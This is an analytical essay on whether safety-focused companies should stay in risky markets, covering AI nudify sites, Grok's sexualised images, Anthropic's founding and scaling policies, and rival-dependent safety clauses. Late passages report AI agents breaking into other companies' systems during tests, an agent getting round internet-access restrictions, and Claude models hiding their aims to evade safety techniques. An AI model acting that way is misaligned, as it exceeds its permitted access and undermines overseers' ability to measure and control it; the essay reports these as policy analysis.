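The size of the market for AI-made sexual images is known mainly from web traffic. Graphika, a company that studies online networks, counted 24 million unique visitors to 34 providers in September 2023. In 2025 Indicator, a publication about digital deception, found 85 sites with a combined average of 18.5 million visitors a month, and estimated that the sites could be earning up to $36 million a year. The two counts used different lists of sites, so they do not show a trend. Neither measures how many images people made,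 since a visitor may make none or dozens.

Other companies served this market when the careful ones refused to, but it doesn't follow that the careful ones should have entered it. A careful nudify vendor could watermark its images, keep records of its customers and delete uploads promptly, but a woman whose classmates pass round a fake nude of her is humiliated whether or not it has a watermark. Only requiring her consent would protect her, and that would rule out most of what these services sell. Without that requirement, a careful vendor would protect nobody, because its product would do about as much harm as its rivals'.

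A company can make a general image model safer by having it refuse to undress people while still editing holiday photographs, just as it can make a voice cloner safer by asking for consent. It can therefore stay in the market for image generation and refuse that use entirely. The argument against ceding markets may support staying, but it gives no reason to let the model undress people.

Indicator found that 62 of 85 nudify sites relied on Amazon or Cloudflare to host or deliver their pages, and 54 had used Google's sign-in system. The sites could replace these services, but probably with slower or less convenient ones. Companies that would never generate the images themselves could therefore still make them harder to sell by withdrawing these services.

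### Grok and the effect of reach

In late December 2025 one large vendor, xAI, in practice stopped refusing to make sexual images of real people. It gave users of X, the social network it owns, an easy way to edit posted pictures with its chatbot Grok. People replied to photographs of women they didn't know with requests to put them in bikinis or transparent clothing, and Grok posted the results publicly, where the women and their followers could see them.

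The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. It classified a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok had posted and scaled up the result, so the estimate for children is based on about 100 pictures. The group counted people in underwear and swimwear as sexualised and did not examine the users' requests, so the total probably includes some images of invented people and some that users made by editing photographs of themselves. The New York Times made a lower estimate of 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or 200,000 a day.

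On 9 January 2026 xAI limited image requests on X to paying subscribers. A few days later it said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothes, and would block such images where they were illegal. When Reuters reporters tested Grok after these changes, it still sexualised most of the photographs they submitted, even when they said the person had not agreed. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same requests.

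Governments moved faster against Grok than they had against the specialist sites. In January, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the British communications regulator Ofcom opened an investigation of X, the European Commission began formal proceedings under its law on large online platforms, and California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop.

The episode is the best available evidence on whether a big vendor's refusal limits harm by limiting its reach. Genevieve Oh, a researcher whose work Bloomberg reported, counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour from Grok over one day in early January. Five other leading sites for such images averaged 79 an hour. The comparison overstates the gap, because Oh chose a day near the height of the craze, and Grok published its images while many nudify services deliver theirs privately. But the ratio was about 85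 to one, so the gap would still be large after a substantial correction.

Most of the Grok users who made these images evidently did so because a tool they already had would do it in seconds, for free and in public. Nudify sites had existed for years without matching what Grok briefly supplied, so if a company of that size had refused, people would probably have made far fewer of these images with other tools. Someone determined to make a fake nude of a particular woman could find another tool, but many casual users would not have bothered.

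### Laws on intimate images

The main US federal law on these images, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including images made with AI. Offenders face up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against platforms that don't.

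The act covers publication, so its main offence may not apply to a company that sells a nudify tool and leaves the publishing to its customers. Local authorities have used other laws against such companies. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify sites, which together had received 200 million visits in six months, and several of the sites later went offline or blocked local users. Others remained available, often run by operators who are hard to identify or based abroad.

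An amendment to the European Union's AI Act bans, from 2 December 2026, AI that makes sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Companies that break the act's prohibitions can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In its negotiating position, the European Parliament proposed exempting systems with effective measures to prevent such images, which would allow general image models to stay on the market while removing nudify services.

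A fine of that size is a serious threat to xAI, which has staff, customers and bank accounts in Europe, but less of a threat to an anonymous site that can reopen under another name. A law that binds only large companies could still prevent much of the harm if most of it comes from the most widely used tools.

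## Why safety-focused companies build frontier models

The companies in the earlier cases were deciding whether to sell a particular product to a particular kind of customer. Anthropic's founders applied the ceding argument to frontier models as a whole. They started a company to build these models in 2021, although they thought the models could become catastrophically dangerous. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) calls this "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than "to cede that ground to developers less focused on safety". Anthropic uses the constitution to train its models, so Claude also learns this argument.

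### OpenAI's earlier version

OpenAI had already reasoned in much the same way in its 2018 charter, saying it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because advocating for safety would not be enough. It also worried that a race late in AI's development could leave no time for precautions. It therefore promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project with good aims that came close to building human-level AI first.

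Several of Anthropic's founders had helped build OpenAI. Amodei was its vice president for research until late 2020, when he and six senior colleagues resigned. One person who spoke with him at the time told TIME that he distrusted Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he wanted to build a more trusted model. Anthropic thus began as the careful alternative to a company that had also set out to be careful. If every group that loses confidence in the leading developer acts on this argument by starting its own company, the number of competitors will grow each time.

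### From prediction to product

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the fullest early statement of the reasoning, begins by predicting that AI will keep improving fast. Some of Anthropic's founders had worked out scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data. The computing power used to train the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, and Anthropic expected it to grow perhaps another thousandfold over the next five years. The company said it might prefer a transition spread over centuries but had to prepare for the much faster one it expected.

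These trends are good evidence that somebody will build powerful AI, but weaker evidence about when. Scaling laws relate a model's performance to the resources that go into it, but how quickly companies commit those resources depends partly on how many are competing. Anthropic's founders had also led the work on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, so they were predicting a trend they had helped to drive.

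Anthropic argues that safety research needs the best models, because some dangers may appear only in systems near human ability and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need full access to a model to retrain it or study its inner workings, so buying access as a customer is not enough.

The best support for this step comes from interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model. In May 2024 Anthropic announced that it had identified millions of "features" in a version of Claude, each a combination of artificial neurons that represents a concept. Its researchers could change Claude's behaviour by switching features on and off. Customers could not have done this without access to the model's internals, though university researchers can study the internals of downloadable models from Meta or DeepSeek. If such models trail the best by six to twelve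 months, as Amodei estimates Chinese models do, having a frontier model gives safety researchers a head start of about that length.

Building frontier models requires money, even if a company doesn't sell anything. In 2024 Amodei told TIME that Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train, and he expected that year's frontier models to cost about $1 billion. Askell and colleagues describe commercial success as central to Anthropic's mission because it pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms.

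### The race to the top

Amodei calls the influence on norms a "race to the top". He compares the industry to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would do better if they cooperated. He says the market rewards companies that take risks and punishes those that act responsibly. He wants to change those incentives, which would require companies to lose something, such as customers or recruits, for having weaker safeguards. His co-founder Jack Clark told TIME that "we will show in business that a safer technology makes more money".

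Scaling policies are the best example Anthropic can give of influencing other AI companies. Anthropic said in March 2023 that it was planning its first one, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies soon after Anthropic published it. They may have copied Anthropic, but the similarity may also have a common cause, because many people at Anthropic and OpenAI had worked together and shared the same worries.

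Other practices are harder to credit to Anthropic. A system card is a report on a model's tests and risks, published with the model's release. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in March 2023, the same month Anthropic launched Claude, so it can hardly have picked up the practice from that launch. Interpretability research also predates Anthropic. Some of Anthropic's staff had already found understandable circuits in image-recognition models, and a rival's interpretability team may have grown out of the same work.

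A common cause would lead companies to adopt similar practices at similar times, even if none copied another. Copying should leave more specific evidence, such as borrowed wording, the same unusual risk thresholds, or a rival's staff saying where they got the idea. A burdensome practice that rivals matched without any government asking for it would be stronger evidence. Early access for government testers doesn't meet that test. According to TIME, Anthropic was the first company to say publicly that it had let Britain's AI Safety Institute test a model before release, but the institute existed to test such models.

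The political scientist Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models used to answer almost any question, even a dangerous one, and have become much more cautious. A race to the top would explain this change, but so would both companies' fear of lawsuits and bad publicity.

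In *Anthropic*, his notes on the 2023 essay, Andy Matuschak complained that the company had not explained why other developers would take notice of its safety work. Anthropic has since offered explanations, but the evidence for them is mostly about timing. The claim that its safety work influences rivals would look weak if they kept only the practices that laws or customers demanded. It would look worse if they loosened their policies soon after Anthropic loosened its own, because Anthropic would then be leading them in the wrong direction.

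### Access to governments

Anthropic has gained access to government. By mid-2024 Amodei and Clark had spent about 18 months building ties with the White House, Congress and the national security agencies, and several employees held security clearances. Amodei was late to an interview with TIME because he had been on the phone with a senior government official.

Access has not brought agreement. Fortune describes senior Trump administration officials as ranging from sceptical to downright hostile toward Anthropic's views on AI safety and regulation, and the Pentagon later expelled the company. Anthropic's advice has not always been self-serving, since it has supported limits on exports of AI chips to China, and Amodei says its positions on chips have made some of its suppliers very angry. Those positions are better evidence that Anthropic is sincere than that it has influence, which the argument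 for being at the frontier depends on.

### Why Anthropic held back Claude

Anthropic held back its first Claude model in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. In an interview reported by NDTV in 2026, Amodei said the company had feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely. Once OpenAI had started the race anyway, Anthropic saw less reason to wait. It launched Claude in March 2023, saying that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

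Amodei thinks "probably the world gained a few months" and that Anthropic probably lost the lead in consumer AI as a result. The gain can hardly have been longer than the time between Claude being ready and ChatGPT's launch. That was about three months if Anthropic finished training Claude in summer 2022, as TIME reports, or perhaps six if it finished in the spring, as Anthropic's account suggests. The gain may have been shorter, since nobody knows whether a chatbot from a start-up of about 50 people would have caused the same frenzy. Amodei told TIME that he suspected the decision was right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

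Anthropic's defenders say its decision to hold Claude back shows that the company will give up a great deal of money for safety. Critics can accept this and still argue that Anthropic's later releases made other companies race, since Anthropic held Claude back because it believed that releasing a powerful model would have that effect.

Amodei answers that the 2022 situation was a "one-time overhang", in which Anthropic briefly had a powerful model that it could choose not to release. Once a rival has released something similar, there is much less to gain by waiting. This is a good defence of releasing the first Claude, which came out after ChatGPT, but a weaker defence of releasing Claude 3, which was by some measures the most capable public model when it came out in March 2024. By then Anthropic had adopted a different rule, which based release decisions on how dangerous a model was and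 what protections were in place. That rule allows a company to release the best model in the world if it is safe enough, even if rivals respond by speeding up.

The episode is also in some tension with the argument that careful companies should not cede markets to less careful ones. In 2022 Anthropic left the consumer market open to a rival, and Amodei considers the few months before the rival arrived a benefit to the world.

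### Money from the Gulf

On 20 July 2025 Amodei sent Anthropic's staff a message, later leaked to WIRED, about seeking investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. His main reason, quoted in *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025), was that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" in capital, and that without it Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". He acknowledged that the investment would enrich "dictators" and called this a real downside, but he thought a company could hardly operate on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

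The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* contrasts the message with Amodei's earlier view that democracies need to set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* takes the message as a sign that even companies known for their ethics were giving up those ethics to pay for data centres.

Amodei's message applies the founding argument for building models to paying for them as well. His reasoning works only if Anthropic's place at the frontier already makes the world safer by enough to outweigh the harm of enriching those governments. Someone sure that it does could justify accepting almost any investor, so the argument needs a separate limit on what the company will do for money.

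It is unclear whether Anthropic needed money from the Gulf in particular. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the company had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion on hand. It had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. The totals don't show how much came from the Gulf, or whether other investors would have supplied the same amount.

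### Would the race have been slower?

A careful company that starts building frontier models also adds competition. Supporters of this choice compare a frontier that includes Anthropic with one where less careful companies do the same work on the same schedule. Critics say the right comparison is with a frontier where the race is slower. Amodei partly agrees, since he accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

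A simple calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose that without the newcomer, 100 safety researchers would have ten years before dangerous AI arrives, which gives them 1,000 researcher-years. The newcomer raises their number to 120 but brings the date forward by a year, so they have 1,080. If it brings the date forward by two years, they have only 960. In general, a newcomer that raises the pace of safety work by a fraction $g$ comes out ahead only if it shortens the available time by less than

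$$\frac{g}{1+g}.$$

With $g = 0.2$ the limit is one sixth of the time, or 20 months out of ten years.

Anthropic could object that a year of research on frontier models is worth more than a year on old ones, which would raise the limit. But hiring more researchers doesn't speed up some preparations. For example, a legislature that needed ten years to write good laws would have less time to write them.

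Anthropic says it wants to speed up safety work more than AI in general, and in 2023 it said it mostly kept its capabilities research unpublished for this reason. It could also once point to its size, because it was the smallest and least well financed frontier developer and could hardly have set the pace alone. That defence has weakened as the company has grown. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier.

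The best evidence would be internal records from rival companies showing why they launched models when they did. The critics' case would be stronger if OpenAI or Google had brought a launch forward because of Claude, and weaker if their schedules depended on chips and data centres, whatever Anthropic did.

Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay training its next model is a small test of the same kind. If no rival slows down in response, Anthropic probably affects the pace of AI development less than its critics think. That would help justify its founding, but it would also suggest that rivals pay little attention to its example.

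### When the argument would tell Anthropic to stop

There will nearly always be a less careful rival close behind, so the ceding argument can justify each new step as easily as the last. Critics can point to Anthropic's latest plans as an example. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus for its 2026 share offering as making "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, the core of the business plan. He says the company claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. This is the same argument about competitors, applied to the step that many people worried about AI regard as the most dangerous.

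Anthropic has a stopping point in principle. In 2023 it described three possibilities: making advanced AI safe could be fairly easy, hard but possible, or essentially impossible. In the last case, the company would gather evidence that safety methods cannot prevent disaster and urge the world to stop. It added that the signs could be sudden and hard to spot, so it should always assume it might be in this situation unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise.

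Anthropic cautiously wants evidence of safety before it relaxes, but Amodei applies a different standard to warnings. He told TIME in 2024 that he would need "very strong evidence" before telling officials about a clear and present danger, and that such a warning would not yet be credible. Anthropic therefore keeps building while the evidence is weak in both directions, since it wants strong evidence of danger before it calls for a halt.

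Critics would have to reconsider if Anthropic gave up a commercial lead because of something it found in one of its own models. It has already shown that it can refuse a customer and delay a training run, though both are much smaller sacrifices than leaving the frontier would be. The supporters' case would be damaged if there were strong evidence that a Claude model was dangerous and Anthropic carried on because its rivals were doing so.

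### Who judges the company's standards

Matuschak also objected that Anthropic's 2023 essay ignored incentives. He wrote that the company's founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to go faster, so a claim that they would resist needed a proper defence. Anthropic's success has made those reasons stronger, and the people who decide whether its presence at the frontier still does more good than harm stand to gain most from concluding that it does.

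Anthropic replies mainly by pointing to its legal structure. As a public benefit corporation, it may weigh its public mission against returns for investors. A separate trust, whose members own no shares in the company, elects some of its directors. But Mowshowitz finds that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The structure protects the company better against impatient shareholders than against founders and employees who persuade themselves that the next compromise is necessary.

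Kreps says that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. She wonders whether Anthropic and OpenAI will rethink some of their guardrails as they face more competition, including from Chinese models that anyone can download. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank that studies AI, told TIME in 2024 that voluntary commitments like Anthropic's "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive", and that governments should therefore not leave companies to set their own thresholds.

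Outsiders can look for signs that money has changed a company's standards by comparing each version of its published rules with the one before. Weakening a rule would not show this if new evidence had suggested that the danger was smaller than expected, but it would be much harder to defend if the company's own estimate of the danger had stayed the same or risen.

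## Safety commitments that depend on what rivals do

The largest change between versions of Anthropic's published rules concerns its rivals. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it has measures that keep the risk acceptably low. In a footnote, it added that it might lower its requirements if another developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect nine months later, devotes an appendix to competitors. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also made parts of their safety frameworks depend on what rivals do.

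### When Anthropic promises to delay

The appendix covers three situations and mostly concerns "highly capable" models. In February 2026 Anthropic defined these as models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. For AI research, its threshold was a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to have one. It will then delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a "significant lead".
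- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety. It will then match or exceed their protections, and delay until it can.
- A competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic has not promised to delay when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, though it could still choose to. The argument against ceding markets is about this situation, which is probably the most likely one, since by Amodei's estimate the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

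Uncertainty also favours continuing over delaying. Both duties to delay begin only once Anthropic has good evidence about its competitors, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether it is in a situation they cover.

A pause also uses up the lead it depends on. Anthropic doesn't say how long a significant lead is, but suppose the company is five months ahead and regards anything over two months as significant. If its rivals keep working at the same pace, the duty to delay lapses after three months, whether or not Anthropic has learned to contain the risk by then.

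By July Anthropic had revised the policy four more times. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic still said that the situation it feared, in which the least careful developers set the pace, had not yet arisen.

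### What Anthropic has to disclose

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. If it goes ahead with a dangerous model partly because rivals would create similar dangers anyway, it must justify that reasoning, which it calls "marginal risk analysis", in the report. The report must compare Anthropic's models and protections with those of its competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

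These requirements let outsiders examine several premises of the ceding argument. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when one of its models poses significant risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from everyone else's. But the requirements don't cover the critics' main concern, which is whether Anthropic's own progress makes its rivals move faster.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally approve a Risk Report and decide what to do with the model. When marginal risk is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. Anthropic must bring in an outside reviewer if a report covers highly capable models and withholds information that a safety researcher would need. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and can publish criticism, but cannot block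 a release.

### Why Anthropic changed its promise

Besides the collective action problem, Anthropic had reason to change its old policy, which could discourage the company from being honest about risk. As GovAI explains, the policy required very costly protections, or even a pause, once a model reached certain levels of capability. Anthropic therefore had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached one, which could have misled the public about the risk.

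This is a fair criticism of the old policy, but the new one has a similar weakness. A company that wants to avoid a delay can now conclude that its model falls just short of highly capable or that its lead is too small to be significant. Outsiders may find the second judgement even harder to check, because it depends on what rivals have not yet released.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from "binding ourselves to the mast". He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone. But he said the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The old policy therefore also had an exception for careless rivals, but Anthropic had to pause unless it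 invoked that exception. Under the new policy, it has no duty to pause until it has good evidence about its rivals.

Commenters on his post argued over how far Anthropic had ever committed itself to a unilateral pause. One pointed to an earlier description of such policies, which said a developer would delay a model if its protections were not ready, and thought it would be odd to read an unstated exception for competitors into that description.

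Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critic's blog post, compares the timing of the change with Anthropic's valuation. The binding commitment was in place when the company was worth $4 billion and still in place at $183 billion, but was gone by $380 billion. The post does not claim that money caused the change, and the dates alone could hardly show that. Anthropic's value rose so steadily that almost any late revision would have coincided with a record valuation, and its models were also becoming more capable over the same period.

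### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses

Under the April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework, which sets rules for models that could cause severe harm, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

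The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework presents its protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all relevant developers had similar ones. Google says its own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt them too.

| Company | What triggers the clause | Effect | Who decides | What outsiders learn |
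|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | Good evidence about its lead or its rivals' safety | A duty to delay begins | Chief executive and scaling officer, sometimes with board and trust | Regular Risk Reports, with a comparison of rivals where it matters |
| OpenAI (2025) | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may relax its requirements | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | That OpenAI has made an adjustment |
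| Google DeepMind (2025) | Other developers don't adopt similar protections | Google may not adopt them either | Internal councils | No announcement required, though Google aims to tell governments of serious unmitigated risks |

OpenAI's safeguards stay in place unless it can show a reason to relax them, whereas Anthropic's duty to delay doesn't begin until it has evidence about its rivals. OpenAI's trigger is a public release, which is easier to observe than a rival's unreleased model. As written, OpenAI's clause is therefore stricter about delay than Anthropic's. Anthropic's policy is stricter about disclosure, and its plans include some protections that don't depend on rivals. For example, it promises to maintain or improve its current safeguards against helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

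OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment to its safety requirements, so outsiders should be able to tell if it uses its clause about rivals. Its best-known safety decisions of 2026 tightened those requirements. If Google left out a protection, outsiders might not know whether it did so because of rivals or costs.

### Falling to the lowest standard

Critics object that if every company's promise depends on what the others do, the least careful one sets the standard for all. Suppose three companies' safeguards score 10, 8 and 5, and each company may drop to one point above its least careful rival. The first two can drop to 6. If a newcomer then enters with a score of 2, all three can drop to 3 without breaking their promises.

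The same rule would have kept all three companies at 10 if they had started there, since none would have had an excuse to drop. Conditional promises can protect a high standard that everyone already meets, but they are a poor way to reach one. Companies also don't have to lower their standards whenever their rules allow it, and Anthropic's fixed protections limit how far its standards could fall.

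OpenAI's condition that an adjustment must not meaningfully increase overall risk helps somewhat, but less than it seems to. Once a dangerous system is on the market, a second may add only a little to the total risk, and a third even less. Each company could honestly find that its own adjustment added almost no risk, even if the adjustments together added a lot.

Conditional promises also require companies to know how careful their rivals are. Sam Altman doubted in November that either OpenAI or Anthropic fully understands the other's safety practices, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share* (2026). Anthropic's duty to match its competitors requires strong evidence, which it will rarely have if Altman is right. Altman also warned that the race could encourage excessive risk-taking, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said much the same about "race conditions",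 as Axios reports. The leaders of all three companies describe this danger, but each company's rules allow it to do less for safety when a rival is careless.

### What happened when companies held back in 2026

Companies held back several times in 2026, which gives some evidence on whether restraint causes companies to lose business to rivals. In the spring Anthropic announced Claude Mythos but gave access only to selected organisations. According to the newsletter essay *AI, at a Crossroads*, Anthropic judged Mythos too dangerous for the public because the model had found serious vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. The essay adds that some observers thought the announcement was overhyped.

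Anthropic's business grew quickly anyway. A Reuters report, *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026), gives third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, up 47 per cent on the second quarter. Given first-half revenue of $16.3 billion, that implies about $4.8 billion in the first quarter and $11.5 billion in the second. Revenue therefore more than doubled while the company withheld its most capable model, Mythos. But Anthropic kept selling its other models, and nobody knows how much more it would have earned by selling Mythos to everyone.

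OpenAI held back training after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July. On 18 August it reported a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. The pause covered the training that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, but still began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

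At about the same time, Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training exercises after its own models had entered real companies' systems during tests. The training exercises were suspended for several weeks. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) says four models gained unauthorised access during exercises that lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic blamed a misconfigured test environment that gave the models internet access.

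Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled in the third quarter relative to OpenAI and others. He attributes this to a period when its models worked less well in practice, users' dislike of several Opus releases, problems with data retention and the impressive performance of Astra. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. None of these explanations involves the suspended exercises, and OpenAI seems to have gained ground despite its own pause. But because both companies paused in the same weeks, their results can't show what happens when only one slows down.

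OpenAI's restraint in September came closer to such a test. It paused training and other work with its most capable models after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access. It said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reports on 28 September said it had also stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. The Swedish article *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, in Dagens PS, cites reports that safety was the reason.

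Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier, ten days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down. The company said he meant future models able to fully automate AI research, which it expected to be possible soon, not models like Opus. In October, when OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $10 billion, or about 14 per cent, to $81 billion.

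If the ceding argument is right, the company that kept releasing models should see a gain of that kind. But customers could still buy the original Astra from OpenAI, and Opus 5.5 might have sold just as well if Astra's successor had come out on time. The increase is also close to Anthropic's previous growth rate of 47 per cent a quarter, or almost 14 per cent a month.

Growth that fast makes the revenue lost to a short pause hard to see. If a two-week pause put such a company two weeks behind, its revenue would be about 6 per cent lower at any given moment. Anthropic's growth slowed from roughly 140 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third for other reasons, so a 6 per cent loss would hardly stand out.

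In its October filing, Anthropic also disclosed that it had delayed the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to improve its protections against theft. Mathur reported that the company held back its next model by at least six weeks in November. Anthropic still sold its shares on 18 November at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, after raising the number on offer by about 19 per cent. But the buyers were paying for years of expected growth, so the price is weak evidence of what they thought of one month's delay.

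These episodes cannot show whether restraint lets less careful rivals take the market, because they were short, they overlapped, and new models came out throughout. Anthropic is also worried about a different case, in which a careful company stops for a long time while rivals with weak protections carry on, and a six-week delay is poor evidence of what a year-long one would do.

### What Anthropic told investors

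Anthropic had to describe the commercial risks of its safety policies when it prepared to sell shares to the public. It told investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, that it must weigh their returns against its public mission. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it takes a "different approach from that of a typical company".

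Ninety-three of the filing's 335 pages describe risks. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that companies going public commonly list many risks. Such lists also help protect a company from later lawsuits. A warning that safety could cost money is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic intends to accept that cost. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices.

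The most concrete cost comes from customers who break the rules. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies or commercial terms. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of roughly $33 billion. Anthropic keeps earning money from these customers while it investigates them, and expects their share of revenue to fall as it enforces its rules better. Some had broken commercial terms that may have nothing to do with safety, so the safeguards alone cost less than the total.

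An earlier draft of Anthropic's prospectus described safety work as "resource-intensive" and its financial returns as uncertain. The draft did not say how much the company spent on safety research, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). Anthropic had separately said that safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. The company also told investors that it believed the market would reward safe and reliable systems. If so, a careful company would have less to fear from competition, and the case for tying its promises to rivals' behaviour would be weaker.

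The draft also showed why a long pause would be hard for Anthropic. New models drive customers' use of Claude, and therefore revenue. Anthropic called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier". It accepts in the public filing that stronger safeguards can delay models and affect its competitive position. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models* calls it a paradox that Anthropic says it must make AI more powerful to make it safer, when more powerful systems are more likely to behave in unexpected ways.

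Anthropic warns that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures, and that its own measures may not fully reduce the resulting risks, NDTV Profit reports. It also warns that a serious accident at any frontier developer could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its business (Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). Anthropic therefore has a commercial interest in its rivals' safety, which makes its calls for common rules easier to believe, though it would have much the same interest if its own safeguards were only average.

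Claude models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims. Anthropic warns that this may make it less able to measure whether its models are aligned, meaning whether they behave as intended. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, links this to the company's growing reliance on Claude for code and research. If Anthropic has more trouble judging its own models, it is unlikely to find competitors' models easier to judge, yet its commitment to match competitors depends on strong evidence that their models are safe.

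Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own. He expects Anthropic to let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others do, but to take the further steps only if the rest of the industry does too. This matches the scaling policy, although the recent delays show that Anthropic will sometimes wait a few weeks without asking for anything in return.

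Anthropic's contracts would make a long pause in releasing models expensive. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) reports that the company has $895.4 billion in contractual obligations, according to an amended filing of 2 November. These include minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, together about $269 billion, that Anthropic largely owes however little computing power it uses. But about 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of the year came from customers who pay according to use. If Anthropic stopped releasing models for a year and customers left, its income would fall much faster than its bills. It could still use the computing power for safety research or to run models it had already released, but the contracts give it a reason to keep releasing new ones that it did not have when it was small.

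In June, Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicted that investors might complain that Anthropic was slow and "too safe" if OpenAI released a more powerful product. Investors cannot vote to end a pause, because the seven founders together hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters and the trust can elect a majority of the directors. They can still sell their shares, which would make it harder for Anthropic to raise more money.

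## What happened when careful suppliers left other industries

The AI companies' pauses of 2026 could not show how much business a careful company loses to careless rivals, but older industries have longer records. Pornography sites, drug manufacturers, factory owners and American drone makers have stopped supplying certain customers or given up part of their business, some by choice and some because a government required it.

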